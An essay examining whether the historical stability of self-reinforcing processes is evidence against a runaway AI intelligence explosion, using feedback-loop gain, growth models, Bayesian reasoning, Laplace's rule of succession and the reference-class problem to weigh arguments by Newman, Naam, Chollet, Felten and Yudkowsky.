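# Does past stability count as evidence against runaway AI progress?

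## Feedback loops, gain and runaway growth

Some skeptics of runaway AI progress argue that economies, technology and nature have always had self-reinforcing processes, and that none has run away. They conclude that the newest such process, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, will not either.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a skeptical essay, describes a feedback loop in which people build an AI system slightly better than they are at designing AI, that system designs a better one, and so on. Much of the dispute over what happens next is about how strong this loop is. Engineers, climate scientists and economists have a precise way to describe a loop's strength, and the skeptics' argument is hard to judge without it.

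### When a loop settles and when it does not

A feedback loop is a process whose output becomes an input to its next round. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that most technologies are arguably part of such a loop, and AI has been part of one for a long time. A familiar example is a microphone near a loudspeaker. The microphone picks up sound, the amplifier makes it louder, and the speaker sends it back into the room, where the microphone picks it up again.

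The gain of a feedback loop is how much of a change comes back after one trip around the loop. If the gain is g, a change of size 1 brings back g after the first trip and g² after the second, so the total effect is S = 1 + g + g² + g³ and so on. The terms after the first add up to gS, so S = 1 + gS, which gives S = 1/(1 − g). For a positive gain, this formula works only when g is below 1. At 1 or more, the terms never shrink and the sum grows without limit.

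| Gain | Total after 10 terms | Total after 50 terms | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | no finite total |

A feedback loop with a gain of 0.5 doubles the initial push and then levels off. A gain of 0.9 multiplies the push by ten, but takes longer to level off. At a gain of exactly 1, the threshold for endless amplification, each pass around the loop adds another full copy of the initial push. At 1.1, each addition is larger than the one before.

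So a strong feedback loop can still settle down. On RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, Gavin (2006), in *Runaway tipping points of no return*, uses the same series to show that a positive feedback (one that adds to the original change) need not spiral out of control. By this account, the Earth's climate has plenty of positive feedbacks but a gain below 1. Skeptical Science's *Does positive feedback necessarily mean runaway warming?* addresses the usual objection: if warming really fed on itself, "why hasn't this happened already?" Skeptics make the same argument about AI, and the series shows where it overreaches. A long stable record is evidence against a gain above 1, but not against feedback in general, or even against a loop that multiplies every initial change by ten.

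The series also shows how little may separate a stable loop from an unstable one. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the total only from 2 to 2.5, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 lifts the total from 10 to 20. At 0.99 the total is 100, and at 1 it grows without limit. A loop could therefore be stable for as long as anyone has watched it and become unstable after a small change in gain. Something has to cause that change, however. If the gain never changed, the loop's past behaviour would be an excellent guide to its future.

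Gain measures how much a signal grows on each trip round a feedback loop, but not how long the trip takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, calls this time the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations and epidemics. It gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its speaker, where each trip takes about a tenth of a second. Some loops in AI research may take months or years per trip. With a gain of 1.1, the size of each addition doubles roughly every seven trips, which takes less than a second for the microphone and seven years for a laboratory that needs a year to build each new system.

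Runaway growth is growth that feeds itself, with no further outside push, until some new limit stops it. There is always a limit, and Skeptical Science notes that an amplifier fed its own output rises to its maximum volume and stays there, rather than getting infinitely loud or blowing up. Someone who walked in late would hear only a steady noise, which is one reason to be careful about inferring a system's history from its present stability.

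### Systems that are already growing

The series describes a system that stays at rest until something pushes it. If the gain is above 1, the system then leaves its equilibrium and does not come back. Economies and technologies are already growing, so a gain above 1 in this sense is not unusual for them.

A savings account that pays 1% interest turns $1 into $1.01 after one year and a little more the year after. By the arithmetic above, the gain is 1.01, which is past the threshold, so the balance never levels off. But the money takes about 70 years to double, and another 70 to double again. A 2018 post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) uses such an account to make the point that exponential growth does not imply an explosion.

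The important question about a growing system is whether its growth rate rises as the system gets larger. Growth is faster than exponential if the rate rises, exponential if it stays constant, and sub-exponential if it falls.

These types of growth are poor guides to speed at any given moment. Computing power grew exponentially, just like the savings account, but by the Princeton post's figures it grew 60% a year for decades, doubling every 18 months, and ended up about ten billion times greater.

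Cunningham and colleagues measure the feedback loop in a growing system by how much the speed of improvement rises when the level of technology rises by 1% and outside inputs, such as the number of researchers, stay fixed. If speed rises by 0.5%, each doubling of the technology makes improvement about 1.4 times as fast, so the growth rate (speed divided by level) falls by 29%. If speed rises by 1%, it doubles along with the level and the growth rate stays constant. If speed rises by 1.5%, each doubling of the technology increases speed 2.8-fold and the growth rate by 41%.

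The threshold here is also 1, which causes a good deal of confusion because it applies to a different quantity. The savings account is above the first threshold, at 1.01, and exactly on the second, since twice the balance earns twice the interest. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the first quantity, comparing AI research to a nuclear pile in which each neutron leads to k new ones. In that scheme, world economic growth, which has been roughly exponential over many decades, has a k slightly above 1. An economist using the second quantity would say that the same economy had not crossed the threshold.

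Growth that feeds itself is common, so skeptics who say that no economy or technology has ever run away must mean that no growth rate has kept rising on its own.

A growth rate can keep rising without the growing quantity ever reaching infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers keep doubling computing speed and themselves run on the faster computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit within four years, so computing speed becomes infinite on a definite date. If the waiting times instead shrink more slowly, to 2 years, 1 year, two thirds of a year, half a year and so on, each being two years divided by the number of the doubling, growth is still faster than exponential. But the first four doublings now take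 four years and two months, and the total waiting time increases without limit, so computing speed never becomes infinite.

A feedback loop with a minimum generation time cannot reach infinity by any date, however large its gain per cycle, and it seems very unlikely that anyone could design, train and test a new AI system almost instantly. The essay's author doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity anyway. Growth would reach a limit first, but a limit many orders of magnitude above the starting point would still allow an enormous rise.

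### Good's argument and the words people use for it

The idea that AI might cross the second threshold goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

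Good's premises do not quite imply an explosion, because they establish that each machine can design a better one but not how much better. Suppose the first machine's successor improves on it by 1 unit, the next successor by half a unit, the next by a quarter, and so on. Every machine builds a better one, forever, but none is ever more than 2 units better than the first. This is the series with a gain of 0.5 again. An explosion requires the further premise that the improvements do not shrink in this way. That premise is about how hard it is to improve AI, and it does not follow from the meaning of "ultraintelligent".

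The Princeton post offers chess as a reason to expect shrinking returns. Over more than 30 years, computers' ratings on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing skill, rose almost linearly while computing power grew exponentially. If designing AI systems is like playing chess, machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly. I don't think this example is strong evidence, because the Elo scale is logarithmic.

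*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the same record shows exponential progress when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether AI progress follows a straight line or a curve can depend entirely on the choice of scale.

Following the whole loop avoids some of this trouble. Cunningham and colleagues start from algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level. Better efficiency makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort improves efficiency. Because the loop starts and ends with efficiency, the scale used to measure capability cancels out.

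Yudkowsky treats the size of the returns from self-improvement as an open question. In the "intelligence fizzle", each further step of performance requires exponentially more computing power, and self-improvement peters out. In the explosion case, an AI system puts its gains straight back into faster processing and better algorithms for its own thinking. Farming, science and computers also brought large returns, but nobody could use them to get a bigger or faster brain. A feedback loop is closed only when every link works, so without this link the loop was open.

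The process is usually called recursive self-improvement, but authors disagree about what the term covers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), an article about the same company, also applies it to AI that only helps to speed up AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses a still broader definition, which ranges from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, whether the gains explode or fizzle out. Cunningham and colleagues remark that some definitions would fit almost any technology since the dawn of humanity.

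The choice of definition matters to the skeptics' argument because recursive self-improvement has a very long and mostly uneventful record under the widest definition, but no record under Anthropic's, since it has never happened in that sense. From here on, the term means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, with or without human researchers.

Self-sustaining acceleration is a narrower idea than faster progress in general, because it requires the growth rate of AI progress to rise even when human labour and computing power stay fixed. Without that condition, a laboratory that hires more people and buys more chips every year may speed up without any feedback loop. Full automation is also different, because AI could take over every research job and progress could still slow down if discoveries became harder to make. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities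 that go to infinity in finite time. Below, the term has its more common meaning of a very fast rise in capability driven by recursive self-improvement.

Their method for calculating a loop's strength is simple enough to do by hand. Strengths multiply along the links of a loop, so three links of 0.9 make a loop of about 0.73, and a single link of zero breaks it. A bottleneck, an input that larger amounts of the other inputs cannot replace, weakens its link as the rest of the system grows. Where several loops improve the same technology, their strengths add. Suppose an old loop, in which existing knowledge helps people find new knowledge, has a strength of 0.6, and a new loop that runs through AI has a strength of 0.5. Either loop would die out alone, but together they come to 1.1 and the growth rate starts to rise, even though the old loop is as stable as before.

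The acceleration might not last long. AI may speed up only some parts of the work, and some of those parts have little room to improve. For example, software that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, an acceleration that sustains itself for a time and stops when the easily improved part reaches its limit.

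## Who argues from past stability, and what the argument assumes

Skeptics who argue from past stability appeal to history in different ways. Steve Newman, a software engineer whose start-up Writely became Google Docs, points to the whole history of the Earth. Ramez Naam, Magnus Vinding and François Chollet point to companies and sciences that already use their own output to improve themselves. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, doesn't name a particular feedback loop, but asks believers in an intelligence explosion to explain why it hasn't happened already.

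### The Earth is still here

Newman's *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023) opens with a parable about a small manufacturer that spends its profits on research, makes its products more cheaply, earns more and spends that on research too, until it has taken over the Earth and begun expanding to other planets. No company has ever done this. Newman's explanation is that a dollar of research may return less than a dollar. For example, a firm that spends $10 million a year making widgets might pay $5 million for a process that is 3% more efficient. It would save $300,000 a year and need more than 16 years to recover the cost.

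Newman then lists other feedback loops that never led to runaway improvement. Teachers train the next teachers, but the quality of education has not spiraled upward. Better chips run the software that engineers use to design chips. Evolution acts on mutation rates and mate choice, which are themselves part of how evolution works. He then gives the argument in its most general form, that since the Earth still exists in its current form, no recursive process in its history "has ever spiraled completely out of control".

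The Earth's survival rules out past runaways that would have destroyed or transformed the planet, but not smaller ones. Newman adds that every such process has reached some limit, but every runaway reaches a limit too. One of his own examples, an invasive species that spreads until it fills all the available territory, would count as a runaway.

Newman wrote that AI could be the first process to break the pattern of past stability, but he didn't think anyone could yet say whether it would. If AI matched the best human researchers, he could imagine progress doubling for several years or just keeping its existing pace a bit longer. If AI researchers were better than any human, he could imagine either a rapid acceleration or a fizzle.

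He also expected coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot to have only a modest effect on AI research. Two years later, *Hyperproductivity* (Newman, 2025) described teams that were reportedly using AI agents to "enter takeoff", with productivity rising every week and no apparent limit. Those reports concern programmers getting more out of existing AI, not AI that builds better AI, so they don't contradict the earlier essay. But they do suggest that the effect of coding assistants on AI research was growing.

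### Companies and sciences that already improve themselves

Naam, a software engineer and science fiction writer, makes a narrower comparison that is closer to AI. Vinding (2020), in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes a 2010 text in which Naam argues that greater-than-human intelligences are already all around us, made up of people working together with software and vast stores of online knowledge. At Intel, which is one of them, engineers use computers to design chips, the chips go into faster computers, and those computers run better simulations and take over more of the design work. Yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger, and so did Google's.

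Naam concluded in 2010 only that neither superintelligence nor self-improvement "always lead to runaway growth". A single counterexample is enough to establish that. To show that AI's loop probably won't run away, one would also have to show that Intel's loop resembles it in the relevant ways.

Naam returned to the example in an essay for the novelist Charlie Stross's blog, around February 2014. An updated version, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, adds that computing power kept doubling at roughly the same pace. Naam also doubts that the first AI smarter than a person would match the tens of thousands of people who had built it, along with their computers. He thinks it would be more likely to get a job offer from a company like Intel than to take over the world. Another novelist, Hertling (2014), disagreed in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, but compared the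 question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, where the answer depends on a string of probabilities that nobody knows well.

The weak point of the Intel example is that much of the loop depended on people. A faster chip speeds up a simulation, but not the thinking of the engineer who reads the results. This matters only if people were holding the process back, an assumption that Vinding, a philosopher, calls questionable. He argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly went to work on software, they would soon run short of hardware and energy. To go any faster, they would have to speed up the entire economy, so whether intelligence can explode depends on whether the economy can.

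Vinding's text is an excerpt from a book he first published in 2016 and revised in 2024. He acknowledges that the growth rate of the world economy has risen rapidly in the past, which is hard to reconcile with Newman's version of the argument. Vinding bases his skepticism on recent trends in economic growth and hardware, not on an unbroken record of stability.

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, uses science as the example. He grants that every discovery gives later scientists better tools and understanding, and that the number of scientists has grown exponentially. But he judges that physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous fifty years.

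In late 2017 Chollet turned this into a general argument in an essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that most systems already improve themselves recursively. Robots help manufacture better robots, empires use conquered resources to conquer more, and invested money earns money to invest. He argued that science is possibly the closest of these systems to a self-improving AI, and that it advances linearly. He did not expect "better brains" to change this loop much. In a later interview clip, the AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he explains that when one part of such a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. He also says that the example of science is not a mathematical proof.

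Whether science advances in a straight line depends on how one measures it. Chollet rejects counts of papers and patents, which mostly reflect how many people work in a field, and asks instead whether important discoveries come closer together over time. This still requires rating the importance of each discovery, and the choice of scale matters as much here as it does for chess ratings. Felten (2018), in *Singularity Skepticism 3*, argues that some scales are more natural than others, but it is hard to say which scale would be most natural for science as a whole.

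Chollet's more recent statements rely less on history. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet calls intelligence a conversion ratio with a best possible value. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, where improvements eventually become marginal. If that is right, it would limit AI even if no earlier feedback loop had existed. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he argues that simply making models larger has run its course and that the field is moving towards systems that adapt to new problems. This view is about which methods will work and is compatible with fast progress.

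### The post Felten never published

Felten set out his doubts in a series of blog posts in January 2018. In one of them, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he says that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that human output had grown faster than exponentially over the long run, and that population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 1%.

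The next day's post, *Singularity Skepticism 2* (Felten, 2018), discusses the savings account and the chess ratings. Felten ends it with another challenge, writing that believers "have to explain, consistently with their other claims, why the Singularity hasn't happened already". He promised to take this up next.

He never did, at least on that blog. Four days later he added a note putting the subject off to a later post, and went back to writing about chess. In *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten (2018) discusses error rates and ends by promising a post on how different AI tasks are connected. The later posts listed under his name are about blockchain, data breaches and a podcast. He doesn't seem to have changed his mind straight away, since in July 2018 the AI researcher Joanna Bryson thanked him for making it clear that AI was very unlikely to cause the singularity (Bryson, 2018).

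The best-known form of the question, "why hasn't it happened already?", came without the argument that was supposed to support it. A believer can easily answer that no machine could yet do the work of an AI researcher, so the self-improvement loop was not yet closed. Answering "consistently with their other claims" is harder. Someone who thinks that any intelligence able to improve its own tools must explode has to explain why human civilisation, which has improved its tools for thinking for centuries, did not. Someone who thinks an explosion needs a loop above a certain strength can explain the past more easily, but has to say why AI would cross that threshold when writing, printing and computers did not.

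### The argument in standard form

Without the examples, the argument looks like this:

1. If feedback loops of this kind could run away, one would have done so by now, and people would know about it.
2. People know of no such runaway.
3. So loops of this kind probably cannot run away, and AI's loop probably will not.

The conclusion follows only if "this kind" means the same thing throughout and includes the loop in AI research. Christiano objects to the second premise. But someone who fully accepts that premise can still reject the argument, because the first premise depends on five further assumptions.

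- The same loop was closed in the past. If AI now does work in the loop that only people could do before, the old record describes a different loop, or an open one.
- Its gain was then what it is now. A century of stability at a gain of 0.9 gives no assurance about a gain of 1.1.
- It had enough time and enough chances. A loop that takes 30 years to go round completes only three trips in a century, and some runaways may need a rare event to set them off.
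- Observers would have survived to notice. If a runaway kills everyone who could record it, the survivors will find a clean record whatever the true danger is. This is the survivorship effect.
- A runaway in progress would have been visible. If its early stages look like ordinary growth, one could be under way already. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed tests for that.

The last condition is harder to meet than it sounds. After ten terms of the series described earlier, the totals for gains of 0.9 and 1.1 differ noticeably, but an observer who doesn't know the gain or the size of the first push could easily mistake one gain for the other.

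Felten's post on error rates illustrates another way that stable outcomes can hide AI progress. In his model, an AI system makes exponentially fewer mistakes over time, but people keep making the decisions themselves until the system is better than they are. Until then, the system adds no value. Its value then jumps, and levels off as its error rate nears zero. Felten meant this as a reason to expect no explosion, since the gains soon stop. But anyone who watched only the value of the decisions would see nothing unusual until AI overtook people.

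Each of the five conditions can be partly met. If a loop resembles AI's in some ways, or has had a few chances to run away, its past stability is some evidence, though weaker than the skeptics suppose. A skeptic who widens the category to get a longer record also makes that record less relevant to AI. Evolution has had countless chances to run away over billions of years, but it is very different from a research laboratory. Intel's loop is much more like the one in AI research, but it has run for only a few decades. Science falls somewhere in between.

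### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose comparison between AI research and a nuclear pile came up earlier, answered Chollet in December 2017 with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. It appeared on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit he co-founded. Yudkowsky considered only whether Chollet's arguments against an intelligence explosion were good, and did not try to prove that one would happen.

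Yudkowsky mainly objects that Chollet treats self-improving AI as harmless because it has precedents. He compares this to saying that a supernova would be nothing new, since thermonuclear weapons also fuse light elements and society has learned to control those. Some category does include both, but what works for a bomb won't necessarily work for an exploding star.

Similarly, if "self-improving" covers every process with a positive feedback loop, Chollet is right that the world is full of them, but a fission bomb also counts, because its neutrons release more neutrons. So broad a definition fails the condition that the same loop was closed in the past. It also casts doubt on the second premise, because a bomb's chain reaction does run away until the bomb blows itself apart. A category wide enough to include robots, empires and savings therefore also includes loops that ran away, and a skeptic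 who wants to exclude those needs a reason to group AI with savings rather than with the bomb.

Yudkowsky also stresses speed. The neutrons in a bomb multiply far faster than neurons fire, and he expects signals inside a self-improving AI to travel quickly too. If he is right, familiar feedback loops are a poor guide to how much warning people would get, because most of them are much slower.

Yudkowsky uses human brains to challenge the condition that the gain has stayed the same. Chollet had written that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but can run no new experiments in physics or biology. They would also have to make do with smaller AI experiments, so he guesses that progress might speed up only 50-fold. The figure is invented, but if Chollet were right, there would be almost no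 speedup, which is hard to believe. The example doesn't show that the gain would exceed the threshold, because it doesn't account for how quickly the remaining discoveries would get harder.

Yudkowsky agrees with Chollet that scientific progress in recent decades has been roughly linear. He blames bureaucracy for much of this, but also points out that no brain can hold everything known in a field and that every new person has to learn it from the beginning. An AI system could pass on its knowledge by copying it. If these human limits held science back, the past gain was low for a reason that may not apply to AI. Chollet's bottlenecks could still be real, but past science can't show how strong they would be for researchers without those limits.

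Yudkowsky's other counterexample is world economic output. Chollet had claimed that no self-improving system achieves exponential progress in practice, and Yudkowsky answers that a graph of world output on almost any timescale shows otherwise. He adds that economies meet bottlenecks all the time but people find ways around them, which is why the world economy did not stop growing for lack of wheat in the year 1200. This answers Chollet's claim about exponential growth well, but it is a weaker reply to the broader argument from past stability, because a skeptic can accept that growth is exponential and still say that its rate has never kept rising on its own.

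The reply barely addresses whether past loops had enough chances to run away, whether anyone would have survived a runaway, or whether people would have recognised one. Those questions matter more for Newman's version, which relies on the whole history of the Earth, than for Chollet's.

### The separate claim that discoveries get harder

Newman, Naam, Felten and Chollet also argue, often in the same text, that each improvement takes more effort than the last. This second argument is easy to confuse with the first. The philosopher David Thorstad's critique has a similar basis. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of it cites bottlenecks, physical and financial constraints, and the weak returns from better hardware.

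This second argument rests on a mechanism that would apply even to a loop nobody had ever closed, so it needs no record of past loops. In a simple version, Naam supposes that the effort of designing an intelligence grows with the square of the improvement, so that twice the improvement takes four times the effort. An AI twice as capable as the team that built it could then design a successor about 41% better than itself, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41. That successor could manage only a further 19%, because the square root of 1.41 is about 1.19, and the next one only 9%. Multiplied together, all the improvements come to 2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), which is exactly 2, so intelligence levels off at twice the first AI's.

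The exponents again form the series with a gain of 0.5, but this result depends on Naam's choice of the square. He took it from the fastest approximate methods in computational chemistry rather than from any measurement of how hard it is to design AI. He also gives protein folding as an example of a stubbornly hard problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since learned to predict the structures of most proteins well, without the exact calculations that Naam rightly called hopeless.

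Chollet's 2012 essay includes a small simulation with a pool of 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and required effort. Researchers take turns, each with the same total effort available, and choose the most valuable combination of the remaining discoveries. On average, the first researcher scores 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concludes from this that science gets exponentially harder. But in an exponential decline, each score would be the same fraction of the one before, and here the second is 39% of the first while the third is 79% of the second.

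Chollet then imagines an AI that studies AI and uses each discovery to work faster. He assumes that each discovery is worth less than the last by a fixed factor, so the discoveries add up to a finite total. The AI's speed therefore levels off while its results keep shrinking, and progress eventually falls towards zero. He allows that progress could look exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make, but the model doesn't indicate how long that stage would last or how far AI would get before it ended.

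The two arguments also depend on different evidence. Proof that AI had closed a link that was always open before would badly weaken the argument from past stability, but discoveries could still get harder fast enough to stop an explosion. If improvements in AI were not getting much harder to find, past stability would provide little reassurance.

Skeptics who argue both that discoveries get harder and that self-improving systems don't explode risk counting the same evidence twice. Chollet cites the slow progress of science as a sign of both. If growing difficulty kept science from running away, then the absence of an explosion in science is mostly a consequence of that difficulty, and adds little to the case against an explosion in AI.

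## When the absence of an event is evidence

Skeptics who argue from past stability treat the absence of an event as evidence. The strength of such evidence depends on how likely we would have been to notice the event if it had happened. Someone who looks around a kitchen and sees no elephant has excellent evidence that there isn't one, but has learned very little about whether there is a flea. The popular slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore not always true, and it doesn't make the skeptics' argument worthless.

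### How far a quiet past should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, makes this exact. Take the hypothesis that feedback loops like the one in AI research run away when they get the chance, and call a past without any runaway a quiet one. The rule is then

P(hypothesis, given a quiet past) = P(hypothesis) × P(quiet past, given the hypothesis) ÷ P(quiet past).

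Suppose someone starts with a 30% belief that such feedback loops can run away. Then out of 1,000 imaginary worlds, the loops can run away in 300 and cannot in 700. All 700 safe worlds have a quiet past, with no runaway. If only 10% of the dangerous worlds would have stayed quiet until now, another 30 worlds also have a quiet past. A person who knows only that the past was quiet could be in any of these 730 worlds. Since 30 of them are dangerous, the person's belief falls to about 4%.

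Now suppose that 95% of the dangerous worlds would have stayed quiet. Then 285 of the 985 quiet worlds are dangerous, so the same record lowers the belief only to about 29%.

| Chance of a quiet past if such loops run away | Belief that started at 30% | Belief that started at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 10% | 4% | 29% |
| 50% | 18% | 67% |
| 95% | 29% | 79% |

The starting belief matters too. Someone who was 80% sure of a runaway and accepts the 10% figure ends up at 29%, and so does the person who started at 30% and accepts the 95% figure. Two people can therefore reach the same final probability while disagreeing about how likely a runaway was to begin with and how strongly past stability counts against it.

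The first column depends on the conditions behind the skeptics' argument, such as whether the same loop was closed in the past. If ten independent loops each had a 20% chance of running away, the chance that none did would be about 11% (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Now suppose there is a 90% chance that no past loop was closed in the way AI's may soon be, and otherwise a 50% chance of a runaway by now. The probability of no runaway is then 90% plus half of the remaining 10%, or 95%. Most of the disagreement about the record is over which of these descriptions is closer to the truth.

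The absence of a past runaway is also strong evidence only if a runaway would probably have left traces that people can find. Critics of Darwin asked where the fossils of intermediate species were, and he answered that the fossil record was very incomplete. The missing fossils did count against him, but only slightly, since few intermediate creatures would have left a fossil that anyone had found. Suppose the hypothesis makes a past runaway 90% likely, but there is only a 20% chance that anyone would know of it today. The chance of a known runaway is then only 18%, so not knowing of one would lower a 30% belief in the hypothesis only to 26%. This matters little for the economy of the last two centuries, where a runaway would be hard to miss, but more for Newman's appeal to the whole history of the Earth, most of which left no detailed record.

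People can also make the opposite mistake and treat calm as a warning. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on Bayesian reasoning, gives the example of Earl Warren, who would soon become one of the most prominent defenders of interning Japanese-Americans. At a congressional hearing in February 1942, a questioner pointed out that Japanese-Americans had so far committed no sabotage. Warren replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested a coordinated attack was still to come.

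Warren's inference works only if a lack of sabotage is more likely when there are saboteurs than when there are none. The same test applies to anyone who treats the absence of past runaway feedback loops as a sign of danger. If such loops cannot run away, that absence is certain, so it cannot be more likely if they can. A believer in runaway AI can argue at most that the absence makes no difference.

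### Counting the chances

The absence of an event is stronger evidence the more chances the event had to happen. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much stronger in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902; English translation of an 1814 work). He starts with an urn that holds two balls, either both white or one white and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. This result is certain if both balls are white, but has a probability of only 1/4 if one is black. If the two cases were equally likely at first, they now have probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5, and the next draw will be white with probability 4/5 + (1/5 × 1/2), or 9/10.

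Laplace then treats every value of the unknown chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. By his rule of succession, if an event has happened n times in a row, the probability that it will happen again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of sunrises, or 1,826,213 days, and got odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise tomorrow.

By this rule, if 20 feedback loops have each had one chance to run away and none has, the probability that the next one will is 1/22, or about 4.5%. If instead each of the last 200 years counts as one trial, the probability of a runaway next year is 1/202, or about 0.5%.

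The rule is much less reassuring over longer periods. After n quiet trials, the probability that the next m will also be quiet is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 200 quiet years, the chance of a runaway is just under 5% within the next ten years and about 50% within the next 200. Counting in days instead of years barely changes these figures. So a quiet record supports confidence mainly about periods much shorter than the record, unless there is some other reason to think runaways are rare.

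The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance, and that nothing else is known about it. Laplace knew that the result depends heavily on these assumptions. He wrote that the odds of a sunrise are incomparably greater for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons, and that if someone changes the coin at every throw, earlier throws "can shed no light upon the future".

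AI research lies somewhere between Laplace's single coin and his changing coins. Past research had the same goals and some of the same obstacles, but people did the thinking. If AI systems take over that work, the past two centuries of research don't count as trials of research by AI. The rule gives a probability of 1/2 when there have been no trials, but that number is only Laplace's starting assumption, not a forecast.

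A forecaster who is unsure whether the old record applies can allow for both possibilities. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it applies, and puts the risk of a runaway at 1% if it does and 30% if it doesn't. The overall risk is then about 11%. Even if a much longer record cut the 1% to zero, the overall risk would still be 10%. Once the record is long enough, finding out whether it applies is therefore far more useful than extending it.

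### A perfect record that predicts nothing

Laplace's changing coins are an easy case, because the person throwing them knows about the change. In *The Problems of Philosophy*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1912) describes a harder case, in which a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell remarks that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have helped the chicken.

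The rule of succession implies that a chicken fed every day for 100 days should be 99% sure of being fed the next day. The record is complete and comes from the same farm and the same farmer, and nothing in the chicken's surroundings appears to have changed. Yet the record doesn't help the chicken predict when the farmer will kill it.

A farmer who keeps a chicken for its eggs feeds it every day, and so does a farmer who is fattening it to eat. The record of meals is good evidence that the farmer is reliable. But each meal is equally likely under both plans, so by Bayes' rule no number of meals is evidence for one plan over the other.

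The chicken example shows that the kind of observations can matter more than the number. Someone who knew the chicken's weight, and the weight at which farmers usually slaughter chickens, could predict far more than someone who had counted every meal. The example does not show that a long quiet record is a reason to expect disaster, since a chicken kept for its eggs has the same record.

A feedback loop whose gain is slowly rising towards the threshold poses the same problem. Suppose the gain goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 over several decades. No year brings a runaway, but none would have if the gain had stayed at 0.5, so counting quiet years cannot distinguish the two histories. Measuring the gain could, because the response to each push would grow from twice the push to ten times. For AI, a decade of measuring how strongly AI speeds up AI research could therefore be more informative than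 a century without a runaway.

### Which past cases belong in the count

To count quiet cases, we first have to decide what counts as a case. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The same event belongs to many categories, and runaways may be more common in some than in others. For example, an AI laboratory that automates its own research is an example of a recursive process, of an organisation that improves its own tools, and of automated research. The invented counts below show how much the choice can matter.

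| Reference class | Past cases, none of which ran away | Chance for the next case by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| All recursive processes | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Organisations that improve their own tools | 20 | 4.5% |
| Fully automated research | 0 | 50% |

The estimated risk is 500 times smaller with the widest class than with the narrowest, even though the evidence about AI is the same. The first row also favors the skeptics because it counts zero runaways. That class includes fission bombs and invasive species, so a fair count would be above zero.

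The narrowest reference class is no better on its own. Every new technology is the only member of some category, so anyone who insists on an exact match can dismiss any record. Someone could have argued in 1990 that the history of the chip industry was irrelevant because no company had ever designed chips with that year's software. That would have been silly, because the new software did a little more of the same work and people still did most of the rest.

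The best way to group past cases is by what determines whether a loop runs away. A loop's gain depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, how quickly improvements get harder to find, and whether some input remains scarce. Intel's history is informative about the second and third factors, since an AI laboratory also has to find ever harder improvements and needs chips and electricity. It is less informative about the first, because Intel's loop ran through human engineers. The Intel record should therefore carry some weight in a forecast about AI, but less than 20 or 30 trials of AI itself would.

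Similar cases can also make a record look longer than it is. Intel, Google and the companies that sell chip-design software all relied on the same improvements in computing. If a single shortage of engineers or electricity would have held all of them back, their histories are closer to one trial than to three. In the second row of the table, if the 20 organisations counted as only three independent trials, the chance for the next case would be 20% instead of 4.5%.

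A forecaster can use several reference classes at once. They might base an initial belief on the record of all recursive processes, adjust it using evidence from research organisations, and then adjust it again using measurements from AI itself. The forecaster still has to judge how relevant each class is, but this approach avoids the worst mistake, which is to choose the class that gives the desired answer and then present the result as if it came from the historical record.

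### Histories that nobody survived

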